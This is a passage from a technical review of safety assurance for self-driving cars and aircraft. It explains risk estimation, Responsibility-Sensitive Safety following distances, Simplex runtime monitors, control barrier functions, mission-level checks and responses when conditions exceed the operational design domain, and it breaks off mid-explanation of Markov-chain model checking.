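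4. During operation, the software enters the current weather, light and speed, and the network produces a level of confidence in the object detector.

The confidence also depends on how the detector was developed. One part of the network represents how much of the training data shows relevant scenarios, and another represents how well engineers tested the detector. A third represents the detector's uncertainty, which the software measures by repeating a prediction with random parts of the neural network switched off and checking how much the results vary.

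Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance connected the network to a simulated car in CARLA, a driving simulator, and changed the weather as the car drove. They showed that the software could calculate a confidence value during the drive, but they give no figures for how well the value predicted missed pedestrians or for collisions with and without it. The study therefore shows that engineers can use a hazard analysis to calculate a number while a car is moving, but it doesn't establish whether that number is accurate.

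The researchers used simulated runs to learn the boundaries of the car's operational design domain, but one pair of rules suggests that these boundaries could be wrong. Using the units in their tables, a car travelling faster than 57 km/h in heavy rain is inside the domain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, and outside it when visibility is better. An engineer would spot this immediately, only because the rules are readable. The same mistake would be much harder to find in a large probability table.

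### Testing a risk estimate against crashes

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, went further and compared their estimates with simulated collisions. They used a bow-tie diagram, which has threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right, with barriers in between. In their example, the threats were pedestrians crossing and vehicles in the way. The first barrier was a neural network that drove by camera, and the second was an emergency brake that relied on radar. The collision rate in a given state *s*, which covers the weather, any component failures and the outputs of the monitors, is:

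collision rate = threat rate × P(first barrier fails | *s*) × P(second barrier fails | *s*)

Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenarios to measure how often the camera-driven network failed to slow for a vehicle ahead. The vehicle was the only threat in each scenario, and they varied the weather and the condition of the cameras. If a barrier failed *k* times in *n* trials under a given condition, they estimated its failure probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so that a few trials without a failure would not produce an estimate of zero.

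Across 600 simulated runs, the estimated risk correlated strongly with actual collisions. Each estimate took an average of 0.3 milliseconds, not counting the time used by the monitors that supplied its inputs. In one run, the camera image became too bright after 27 seconds, and the car crashed 11 seconds later. Those 11 seconds would have been plenty of time to stop if the car had acted on a warning.

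These results are much better evidence than a confidence value on a screen, but the conditions were favourable. The software received the exact weather from the simulator, whereas a real car has to estimate it. The simulated car also crashed fairly often, which made its failure rates easy to measure. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling would rarely find the failures of a more refined system.

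Multiplying the two failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently once the state is known. Suppose that in rain the camera network fails 30 percent of the time and the brake 20 percent of the time. Multiplying gives a 6 percent chance that both fail. But suppose half of the rain is drizzle, in which they fail 10 and 5 percent of the time, and half is a downpour, in which they fail 50 and 35 percent of the time. The averages are still 30 and 20 percent, but multiplying within each kind of rain and then averaging gives 9 percent. An estimate that treats all rain the same is too low by a third, because the downpour weakens both barriers at once.

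### A following distance based on the worst case

Engineers can avoid estimating most of these probabilities by assuming that others will behave badly in plausible ways and keeping enough distance to avoid a crash if they do. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed the best-known rules of this kind, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology. They considered statistical proof of safety impractical because a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car causes less than one death per billion hours, and repeat this whenever it changed the planning software.

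Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash, based on the legal idea of a duty of care. It does not promise that the car will never crash, because a car boxed in on a highway can do nothing if a neighbour swerves into it. Its rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and being careful where visibility is limited. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes RSS as more a way of breaking safety down into conditions that engineers can check than a way of driving.

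For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + ρ*a*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car, *w* is the speed of the front car and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car's greatest acceleration is *a*, its least braking is *b*, and the front car's greatest braking is *c*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming it accelerates as hard as it can. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last is the distance the front car travels while braking as hard as it can. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

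With both cars at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), a response time of 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 metres per second squared, the calculation is:

*d* = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

If *b* falls to 3, the third term rises to 77 and *d* is about 62 metres. If *b* stays at 4 but the response time rises to one second, *d* is about 63 metres. Network delays would add to the response time in proposals such as *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026), which applies the rules to driving software that runs on computers outside the car.

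The rule works because two cars that start at a safe distance can't collide without first coming too close. Once they are too close, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The formula guarantees enough room for this, and the same argument applies the next time the cars come too close. With several cars nearby, the software can calculate a limit for each one and obey the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) presents a computer-checked proof that cars following the rule for distance along the lane do not collide.

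The proof covers only the model, which depends on its parameters. If the front car brakes at 10 metres per second squared, the 43-metre gap is 5 metres too short, and in the worst case the rear car would hit the front car at about 23 km/h. Raising *c* protects against this but increases the distance. With an infinite *c*, the car would treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values. Even the worst case in RSS is therefore partly a judgement about how other people are likely to drive.

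### What the worst case costs

Longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane can carry per hour. If every car is 5 metres long and travels at 20 metres per second, about 1,500 can pass each hour with gaps of 43 metres and about 1,070 with gaps of 62 metres. Choosing one parameter cautiously therefore reduces the lane's capacity by more than a quarter.

Part of this caution protects against situations that can't occur. An engineer who wants one set of values for all weather has to assume that the rear car brakes weakly, as on a wet road, and the front car brakes hard, as on a dry one, even though both are on the same road. If rain reduces *b* to 3 and *c* to 6, the safe distance is 54 metres instead of 62. Fraunhofer makes a similar complaint, comparing RSS with the light barriers that stop a factory machine whenever someone reaches in, and recommends different values for dry roads, heavy rain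 and snow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also allow the values to change with road conditions, so the objection applies more to fixed parameters than to the formula.

Other drivers also respond to the gap. If a car travelling at the same speed moves into the middle of the 43 metres, it leaves about 19 metres in front of the robotaxi. To restore a safe distance, the robotaxi must brake at 4 metres per second squared for about a second, slowing to roughly 57 km/h. Whoever is behind has to brake as well, and another driver may move into the new gap. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models people who take advantage of automated cars in this way. In the model, road capacity fell by about 1 percent if each disturbance lasted 5 seconds and by about 9 percent if it lasted 25. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how long the disturbances last.

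Some automated cars are this cautious. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) rated one vehicle's behaviour on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. In one set of 108 test runs, 98 were ultra-conservative. In another set of 108, in which a car cut in front, only 20 were, while 36 were normal and 18 were assertive or aggressive. The vehicle was evidently most cautious when it had the most room. All 12 runs in which the other car left a gap of about 5 metres or more were ultra-conservative, but most runs with gaps under 2 metres were not. The ratings don't show whether a worst-case rule caused this behaviour.

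### What a prediction saves and how it fails

A human driver who sees a pedestrian waiting at the kerb does not brake as if the pedestrian were certain to step out. Trapp wants cars to judge risk in a similar way, by identifying what people intend, estimating how likely the alternatives are, and reassessing as the situation develops. In his braking example, this lets the car wait until it is 9.6 metres from a pedestrian before braking, instead of 24.1 metres, because it can still make an emergency stop if needed.

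A car travelling at 50 km/h covers the 14.5 metres between those two distances in about one second. If the pedestrian turns away during that second, the car avoids an unnecessary stop and the traffic behind it keeps moving. Applying RSS to every pedestrian as strictly as to every car ahead would lose this benefit.

The car may not have that reserve. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared. If it waits to brake until the pedestrian is 9.6 metres away and she then steps out, it will hit her at about 35 km/h, even if it responds instantly. This happens only if the prediction that she would wait and the estimate of the road's grip are both wrong. If each were wrong one time in a hundred, independently, both would be wrong one time in 10,000. But rain at night makes the road slippery and also makes it harder to see which way someone is looking, so the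 real figure could be much higher.

A shared error can also lower the estimated risk as the actual risk rises. If fog hides pedestrians from a car's cameras, the software detects nobody near the road, estimates a low risk, and may allow a higher speed.

Worst-case rules also have this problem, but to a lesser degree. RSS doesn't need to forecast what the car ahead will do, but it needs that car's position and speed, and it can't keep a distance from something the sensors have missed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with missed objects by having at least two independent subsystems detect each one, which they say reduces the data needed for validation from a billion hours to about 100,000 hours. If two subsystems each fail once in about 32,000 hours and are independent, they will both fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables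 both, such as thick fog, they will fail together about thirty times as often. Both approaches therefore assume independence, which is very hard to check, although RSS relies on it for fewer things.

*Safety-Counter-Player* (Trapp, Herd and Frank, 2025) leaves prediction to the counter-player and keeps the safety-player as a last resort. This arrangement is better, provided the safety-player uses a braking distance suited to the actual road. On a wet road, the safety-player would have to intervene at 19 metres instead of 9.6, and most of the saving would be lost.

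A car can slow down on weak evidence, but it should need much stronger evidence before it shortens its following distance. Slowing down for ice that isn't there delays the trip by a few minutes, while following too closely on a road wrongly judged to be dry can kill someone. Trapp's design reflects this by assigning an integrity level to the position and map data used in the risk model. If a car relaxes a level C requirement because its map places it on a highway, an error in the map can do as much harm as the malfunction the requirement was meant to prevent.

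## Keeping each action within safe limits

A planner that contains a neural network can propose a dangerous command even when the car's risk estimate is right. Engineers usually can't prove that such a planner is safe, but they can put a simpler program between it and the brakes and steering. This architecture, called runtime assurance, uses a monitor to check a complex controller's commands and correct or replace any that threaten safety.

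The complex controller can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

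### The Simplex architecture

Engineers developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to safely upgrade the control software of a running system. An advanced controller does the normal work and can be as complex as needed. A backup controller does something simple that engineers can verify, such as braking in a straight line. A decision module checks each command from the advanced controller and switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup can't recover.

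The system has to switch to the backup controller well before it breaks a safety limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall but can no longer avoid it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines recoverable states as states from which the backup controller can keep the system within its limits from then on. The decision module has to keep the system in a recoverable state.

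Take a car travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, with a backup controller that brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 15²/(2 × 5), or 22.5 metres, to stop. Ten times a second, the decision module goes through three steps:

1. It calculates the car's position and speed one cycle later if the car carries out the planner's command.
2. It checks whether the backup could still stop the car from there.
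3. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it applies the backup instead.

If the planner keeps commanding a constant speed, the car gets 1.5 metres closer to the obstacle each cycle. The module accepts these commands until the obstacle is 24 metres away, and then the car brakes fully.

The safety proof covers the backup and the decision module but not the planner, so developers can retrain the planner without repeating the proof, a big advantage for a company that updates its software every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues add that developers still need some confidence in the main controller, because runtime assurance is not a substitute for that confidence.

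Even the backup controller does not always need to be proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with checks during operation. The backup controller proposes a complete manoeuvre, and the software verifies that it is safe before relying on it. If a later proposal fails the check, the system can still carry out the last one that passed. Engineers can therefore use a neural network as the backup, provided the software can predict accurately where each manoeuvre leads.

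The decision module also needs a rule for when to return control to the planner. If it does so as soon as the car is recoverable again, the planner may immediately repeat the command that caused the problem, and the car will alternate between full braking and none. Many designs therefore keep the backup in control until the system is well inside the safe region.

### A proof in the model and a test on the robot

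In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested Simplex on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated the recoverable states for different path curvatures in advance, which took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup controller. While driving, the robot estimated the curvature ahead and looked up the matching states. They reversed the main controller's steering commands to provoke interventions.

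The first tests used a simulation with the same equations as the safety calculation. Looking one control cycle (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the robot stayed within 0.98 metres of its path in all 4,000 runs. Later tests used the real robot and a more detailed simulation that included wheel slip and sensor noise. The table shows the largest deviation in any of these tests.

| Look-ahead | Detailed simulation, circular path | Real robot, circular paths |
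|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The real tests included tighter curves, so the two columns don't compare only simulation with reality. Still, the real robot strayed more than 11 metres under a method that was safe in its own model. A longer look-ahead fixed this by making the backup take over earlier. But Jäger and colleagues chose its length by experiment, so the robot's safety depends partly on testing, not only on the proof.

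A neural network then controlled the robot on an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the backup took over about once per run, for roughly a second at most. The decision module needed 0.03 milliseconds per cycle on average and 4.1 at worst, out of 50 available. Three runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show the check can run fast enough on a real machine.

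### Control barrier functions

A Simplex system does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A control barrier function lets the software make smaller corrections earlier. It is a number *h* that is zero or more when the system is in its safe set and negative outside it. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, *h* can be the distance left over after a full stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*² / 2*b*

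Here *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* is the car's speed and *b* is the hardest braking it can rely on. The filter then requires:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The margin *h* may shrink no faster than a rate proportional to its current size. It therefore never falls faster than an exponential decay, which approaches zero without crossing it. The constant γ sets how quickly the car may reduce its margin.

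The filter selects the command closest to the planner's from those that meet this condition. Each obstacle adds its own condition, and a small optimisation program finds the closest command that satisfies them all, if one exists.

Suppose the car is 30 metres from the obstacle at 15 metres per second, with *b* = 5. Its stopping distance is 22.5 metres, so *h* is 7.5 metres. If the car brakes at a rate *a*, the distance shrinks by *v* metres every second while the stopping distance shrinks by *va*/*b*. The condition becomes:

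−*v* + *va*/*b* ≥ −γ*h*, so *a* ≥ *b*(1 − γ*h*/*v*)

With γ = 1 per second, the car must brake at a rate of at least 5 × (1 − 7.5/15), or 2.5 metres per second squared. The filter changes nothing if the planner already commands braking at 3, but applies 2.5 if the planner commands a constant speed. When *h* reaches zero, the car must brake at the full 5.

The value of γ determines how early the filter acts. With γ = 1, it starts to brake when *h* falls to 15 metres, which at this speed is 37.5 metres from the obstacle. At 30 metres from the obstacle, it would require no braking with γ = 2, but 3.75 metres per second squared with γ = 0.5. A low value gives passengers a gentler ride but makes the filter interfere with the planner more often.

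Hobbs and colleagues say these filters remove the abrupt switching of Simplex, but Jäger and colleagues list rapid on-off corrections as one of their drawbacks. Measurement noise probably explains the difference. In the example, a 1-metre error in the distance changes the required braking by 0.33 metres per second squared when γ is 1, but by 1.7 when γ is 5. A filter that is smooth with perfect measurements can therefore make a real car jerk.

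It is also hard to find a suitable *h* for a machine with complicated dynamics. One solution is to simulate a backup manoeuvre from the current state and use the smallest safety margin along the way. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, did this on a modified F-16, with a level 180-degree turn as the backup. Their system, Guardrails, mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

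command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−β*h*) for *h* ≥ 0

λ is almost zero when the aircraft is far from any limit, so the pilot flies normally, and it reaches 1 at the limit, where the backup has full control. The constant β sets how close the aircraft must come to a limit before the backup has much influence.

In September 2024, a test pilot tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and g-force. Guardrails completed all 14 planned tests and kept the aircraft within its altitude and airspace limits. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complex than the model's. Singletary and colleagues count these tests as successes, which is fair for a 4 g limit with a safety margin above it. A similarly small overshoot would matter much more if the limit were the distance to a pedestrian.

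Sharing control also had drawbacks in the tests. When the pilot kept pushing towards the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed up and down as authority shifted between the pilot and the backup, and near the floor Guardrails began to act earlier than necessary. Giving the backup more authority would have reduced the bobbing, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some control.

### What happens when perception is wrong

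The proof behind a barrier function assumes that the software's estimate of the state is correct. Suppose that perception in the car example measures the distance to the obstacle as 30 metres when it is 20. The car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the true *h* is −2.5 metres, but the filter calculates an *h* of 7.5 metres and approves a state from which the car cannot stop in time.

Even full braking at that moment would end in a collision at 18 km/h, and the filter commands only half of full braking. If the error persists and the planner's command is to hold speed, the car will brake gradually harder and hit the obstacle at about 33 km/h. This happens even though the filter works as designed, because its guarantee depends on receiving an accurate distance.

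An error in *b* has the same effect. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 metres per second squared, it needs 37.5 metres to stop, and the true *h* at 30 metres is −7.5. If perception misses the obstacle, the filter has no distance to put into the formula, so it doesn't restrict the planner. Simplex has the same weakness, because its decision module also relies on the estimated state.

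Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. If the perceived distance may be up to 10 metres too long, the filter can subtract 10 metres before calculating *h*. In the example, it would then brake fully, but still too late. A car that had used this margin throughout the approach would have stopped in time. The drawback is that the car begins to brake at 47.5 metres instead of 37.5 even when perception is accurate.

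Researchers have developed more refined versions of this margin:

- *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) constructs a set for the estimated state such that, as long as the estimate stays inside it, the true state is safe.
- *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) proves that its filter keeps the original guarantee for small errors. Beyond a threshold, it guarantees only that the system stays within a larger set. For a car, that larger set could extend a few metres past the obstacle.
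- *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) compares two older approaches. Filters that use a single estimate plus a margin tend to allow collisions as the error grows. Filters that look for a command safe in every possible state become too cautious when it is unclear which way to steer round an obstacle.

All of these need an estimate of how large the error can be. A conformal prediction range could supply one, though in fog it can contain the true value less often than intended. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems should also monitor whether their operating assumptions still hold. For example, a car could stop using a braking figure for dry roads once its wheels began to slip.

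### Checking whether the mission is still possible

A command can pose no collision risk and still be wrong. The Waymo cars that entered closed freeway lanes could have passed a check for obstacles if the lane ahead was empty. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) add a second check, which tests whether the car could still complete its mission after following the command. A mission consists of checkpoints the car must pass, a goal, areas it must not enter and a limit on fuel or time.

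Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts the car's state several steps ahead. At each step it checks physical safety, such as time to collision and distance to the road's edge, and whether the car can still complete the mission. It accepts the command only if every predicted step passes both checks. Otherwise, the car follows its lane at reduced speed.

Tsai and Hariri tested this in a highway simulator, where they made the planner skip checkpoints, head for restricted areas or waste its budget. They ran each of six methods 108 times, and the table shows four of them.

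| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Average fallbacks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No runtime assurance | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex, physical safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission check on the current state | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Mission and safety check on predicted states | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The 95 percent margins on the completion rates are 8 or 9 percentage points, so the improvement is too large to be chance. However, comparing the new monitor with Simplex mostly confirms that a monitor can't detect violations of rules it doesn't contain. The mission check on the current state is a more useful comparison because it did contain the rules. It detected many of the faults but did not complete more missions, because it often intervened after the mission had become infeasible.

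Extending the new monitor's predictions from one step ahead to four also cut fallbacks from about 17 per run to about five and raised mission completion from 52 to 72 percent. Longer predictions added almost nothing. In a smaller test with 36 runs per method, a neural network trained for highway driving completed 28 percent of missions alone, 25 percent with a Simplex monitor and 75 percent with the new one.

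More than a quarter of missions still failed. In all 30 failures that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback had activated but was not enough, and 24 involved a breakdown of physical safety. They attribute the failures mainly to weak recovery rather than weak detection, although detection was late or absent in nine. Slowing down in a lane is a poor response when dense traffic is closing in from behind. When a monitor rejects a bad command, the system still needs a good one to replace it, and choosing what to do when no safe action remains is a separate problem.

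The monitor also needs information about which areas are restricted. The simulator supplied it, but if a robotaxi misreads a row of cones, the mission check will approve the closed lane.

### The cost of false interventions

A monitor that intervenes unnecessarily can cause accidents. Suppose a monitor checks 20 commands a second and wrongly triggers hard braking once in a million checks. Each car would have a false alarm about every 14 hours of driving, and a fleet with 1,000 cars on the road would have about 72 an hour. Each one could cause a rear-end crash.

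People also switch off systems that interrupt them. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots disable it. The developers therefore ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. Based on the results, they decided that an automatic pull-up does not count as a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still succeed, since an alert pilot would already have acted. Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, or turn the system off.

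The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An elevator door that reopens for no reason wastes a few seconds, so designers accept many false alarms to avoid closing it on someone. A robotaxi falls between the elevator and the fighter jet. Its passengers can't switch off the monitor, but its developers can switch it off or weaken it, as Uber did when it added a one-second braking delay before the Tempe crash.

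Some false alarms come from the data a monitor uses. Jäger and colleagues had their robot estimate the curvature of its path from nearby waypoints. A short stretch of path produced noisy estimates and unnecessary interventions, while a long stretch could hide a sharp bend and delay a necessary intervention. They used the longer stretch on the real robot, which reduced false alarms but increased the risk of missing a real danger. There was still a brief false intervention when the robot's navigation software recalculated the route.

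### A guard and a planner that avoids it

Trapp's design reduces interventions without weakening the guard. The guard, which he calls the safety-player, sends an alertness value to the planner, or counter-player, which uses it to try to avoid triggering the guard.

In the car example, a Simplex guard waits until the obstacle is 24 metres away and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A planner that receives a rising alertness value at 56 metres can stop at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, so the guard never acts. If the obstacle turns out to be a plastic bag, the planner can speed up again, and nobody has felt an emergency stop.

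The alertness value resembles λ in Guardrails but is used differently. Guardrails mixes the backup command into the pilot's command, so the two can work against each other. In Trapp's design, the planner changes its own plan before a conflict arises, which should make the ride smoother if the planner responds appropriately to the warning.

Trapp says that the planner must still be highly reliable and follow basic safety principles, even though it needs no safety certificate. A simple calculation supports him:

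rate of unsafe outcomes = rate of interventions needed × P(guard fails, given that it is needed)

If the guard fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and the planner needs it once in 1,000 hours, the pair fails once in 10 million hours. With the same guard, a worse planner that needs it every 10 hours brings that down to once in 100,000 hours. If both depend on the same faulty camera, the guard will also fail more often when the planner needs it. Keeping the planner outside the safety-critical path reduces the certification work, but safety still depends on the planner's quality.

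### The aviation standard

Nobody can show by testing that a large neural network meets the one-in-a-billion failure rate that engineers expect of critical aircraft systems. F3269, a standard from ASTM International titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for meeting safety requirements. The standard covers complex functions and commercial products whose makers did not follow traditional aerospace processes.

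The first edition of the standard applied to unmanned aircraft and drew on the Simplex architecture. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the second allowed other kinds of filter. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasons for the revision in *ASTM F3269*. The group includes staff of Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration, so the approach has attracted interest beyond universities.

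The standard's architecture allows several backup functions side by side, such as one to avoid the ground and another to stay out of forbidden airspace, and two may be triggered at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so it may cross an airspace boundary to avoid hitting the ground. A single integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that respects both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. Robotaxis face similar conflicts, such as when braking for an obstacle ahead would cause a collision from behind.

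Carmakers can borrow this architecture, but the monitor's inputs are much harder to assure in a car. Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain, which doesn't move. A robotaxi's monitor needs the current positions of pedestrians, cars and cones, which usually come from a neural network. Runtime assurance can spare engineers from proving that the planner is safe, but they still need evidence that the perception feeding the monitor is good enough.

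## Responding when conditions exceed the design

A runtime monitor that rejects a planner's command can usually brake in the lane instead, as long as the vehicle is within its operational design domain. Once conditions exceed that domain, this backup may be no better suited to them than the planner is. For example, a robotaxi on a flooding street can drive on into deeper water, or it can stop and block the only lane that other cars can still use.

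The car therefore has to recognise that it is leaving its domain, preferably before it has left, and decide how much of its task to give up.

### Detecting the edge of the domain

Some limits of a domain are easy to monitor because a sensor can measure them. In 2022 Waymo introduced a numerical measure of visibility that its cars calculate from their own sensor readings, in effect making each car a mobile weather station (ActuIA). Waymo was already using what it knew about the weather to help decide how to operate at a given time and place (Waymo, 2022).

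Engineers then have to choose a threshold. For visibility, they can derive one from the car's stopping distance. If the car reliably detects people at a distance *D*, responds after a time ρ and brakes at a rate *b*, its speed *v* is low enough when:

*v*ρ + *v*² / 2*b* ≤ *D*

A car that detects people 40 metres away, responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 metres per second squared can travel at up to 58 km/h and still stop in time. If fog cuts the detection distance *D* to 20 metres, the limit falls to 39 km/h. An operating domain that includes fog this thick must also include a speed limit for it.

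Using the same threshold to stop and restart service can cause repeated interruptions when a condition hovers around it. If cars leave service when visibility drops below 20 metres and return as soon as it rises above 20, a drifting fog bank could stop and restart the fleet several times an hour. Engineers can avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for returning, such as visibility that stays above 40 metres for fifteen minutes. Separate limits on each condition can also miss dangerous combinations. A detector that works in daytime rain and on dry nights may still fail on a rainy night.

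A vehicle can measure other attributes only when it is too late to avoid them. A camera can show that a street is flooded but not how deep the water is, and a car can't measure the depth with its wheels until it has driven in. Operators therefore also rely on forecasts and official warnings. Waymo paused its San Francisco service after a flash flood warning in December 2025, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. In May 2026 the company stopped running in several cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Quartz (2026) reported that it acted on a forecast of severe weather in Dallas and Houston, but in Atlanta it acted the day after an incident with an unoccupied car.

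Acting on forecasts means accepting many false alarms. Suppose a day without service costs a company 1 unit and a flood that catches its cars costs 20. Pausing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of such a flood is above 5 percent. On days when the chance is just above that, about 19 in 20 pauses will prove unnecessary. If nearly all of the company's pauses proved necessary, it would be pausing too rarely.

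A system can't check a threshold for a condition that nobody listed. Novelty detectors can flag some unfamiliar images, though they miss many. A fleet operator can also watch for symptoms, such as cars pulling over unexpectedly. Suppose 300 cars are on the road, and on an ordinary day an average of three pull over unexpectedly in any ten-minute period. If cars normally stop independently of each other, the probability of at least 15 stopping in the same ten minutes by chance is less than one in a million. A harmless event such as a street parade could also cause a cluster of stops, so somebody should look at the camera images before stopping the whole fleet. But the method can detect a flood, a blackout or a condition nobody listed, which no individual car could do from its own few stops.

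### From slowing down to stopping

A system outside its domain has four main responses. They differ in how much of the task the system gives up.

| Response | Example | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slower or restricted operation** | The car drives at 39 km/h in fog. | A reliable estimate of how far the car can detect people | On a fast road, someone hits the slow car from behind. |
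| **Changed plan** | The car takes another street to avoid deep water. | Current information about which streets are open | The other street is flooded too. |
| **Remote assistance** | The car asks a person whether it may cross a junction where the traffic lights are out. | A free member of staff and a working connection | Hundreds of cars ask at once. |
| **Minimal risk condition** | The car pulls over and switches on its hazard lights. | A safe place to stop, and a safe way to reach it | The car blocks a fire engine or stands in rising water. |

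Engineers call the first response graceful degradation, which means continuing with reduced speed, functions or scope instead of stopping. A whole fleet can do this. When Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026, it kept running on ordinary streets in the same cities, so passengers could still get rides, though their trips took longer.

A minimal risk condition is the stable state, usually a stop, that a system tries to reach when it cannot continue its task safely. A car can do this by stopping in its lane, pulling over, or driving to a car park. The car park is generally the safest option, but it takes the longest to reach and requires the most from a system that has just detected that it cannot continue safely. A car that has lost its cameras may only be able to stop in its lane.

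The table's order is slightly misleading about remote assistance, because the car usually has to stop before it can wait for an answer. At 50 km/h it travels 14 metres a second, and a person needs several seconds just to look at an unfamiliar scene. The car therefore needs a safe stopping place even for a response meant to avoid a long stop.

### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

Researchers on self-adaptive systems, which change their own configuration during use, organise such responses as a feedback loop. *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) describes a loop that monitors the system and its surroundings, analyses whether the system still meets its goals, plans another configuration if it does not, and executes the change. If no configuration meets the goals, the loop lets the system degrade gracefully. The four functions share knowledge, such as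 models of the system and its requirements, so researchers call it a MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute, knowledge).

For a robotaxi in heavy rain, monitoring might measure a visibility of 20 metres and a speed of 50 km/h. Analysis shows that the car can't stop within the distance it can see. Planning compares a lower speed with a different route, and execution sends the new speed limit to the car's planner. The fleet needs its own loop, which can compare reports from hundreds of cars and close a district to all of them. This loop is slower and may take minutes to respond, while a car's loop takes a fraction of a second.

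The loop can adapt only what its designers left adjustable. In the second stage of their survey, Hezavehi and colleagues asked 51 researchers in the field whether engineers could build self-adaptive systems that cope with unanticipated change, and over 70 percent thought so. This is weak evidence that engineers can build them, because people who work on such systems are likely to be optimistic about them.

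### Building a new controller during a voyage

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Proma and colleagues, April 2026) presents SAVE, a method intended to give the loop a mathematical guarantee outside the operational design domain. Vázquez, Proma and colleagues apply it to an autonomous ship that must avoid two types of crewed vessel.

Before the voyage, engineers divide the domain into situations, each a combination of attribute values, such as few vessels of type A, none of type B, and a short time to collision. In the paper's example, two attributes have three values and one has two, which makes 18 situations. Engineers then use test data to estimate how often the ship moves from each situation to every other one, or to a failure. This produces a discrete-time Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only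 on the present one.

A small invented chain shows how such a model works. Each row gives the probability of moving from one situation to the next.

| From | To open water | To crossing traffic | To close encounter | To collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Open water** | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| **Crossing traffic** | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| **Close encounter** | 0% | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Probabilistic model checking is an automatic way to calculate whether such a chain meets a stated requirement. For a limit on failures within *k* steps, the software applies this rule repeatedly:

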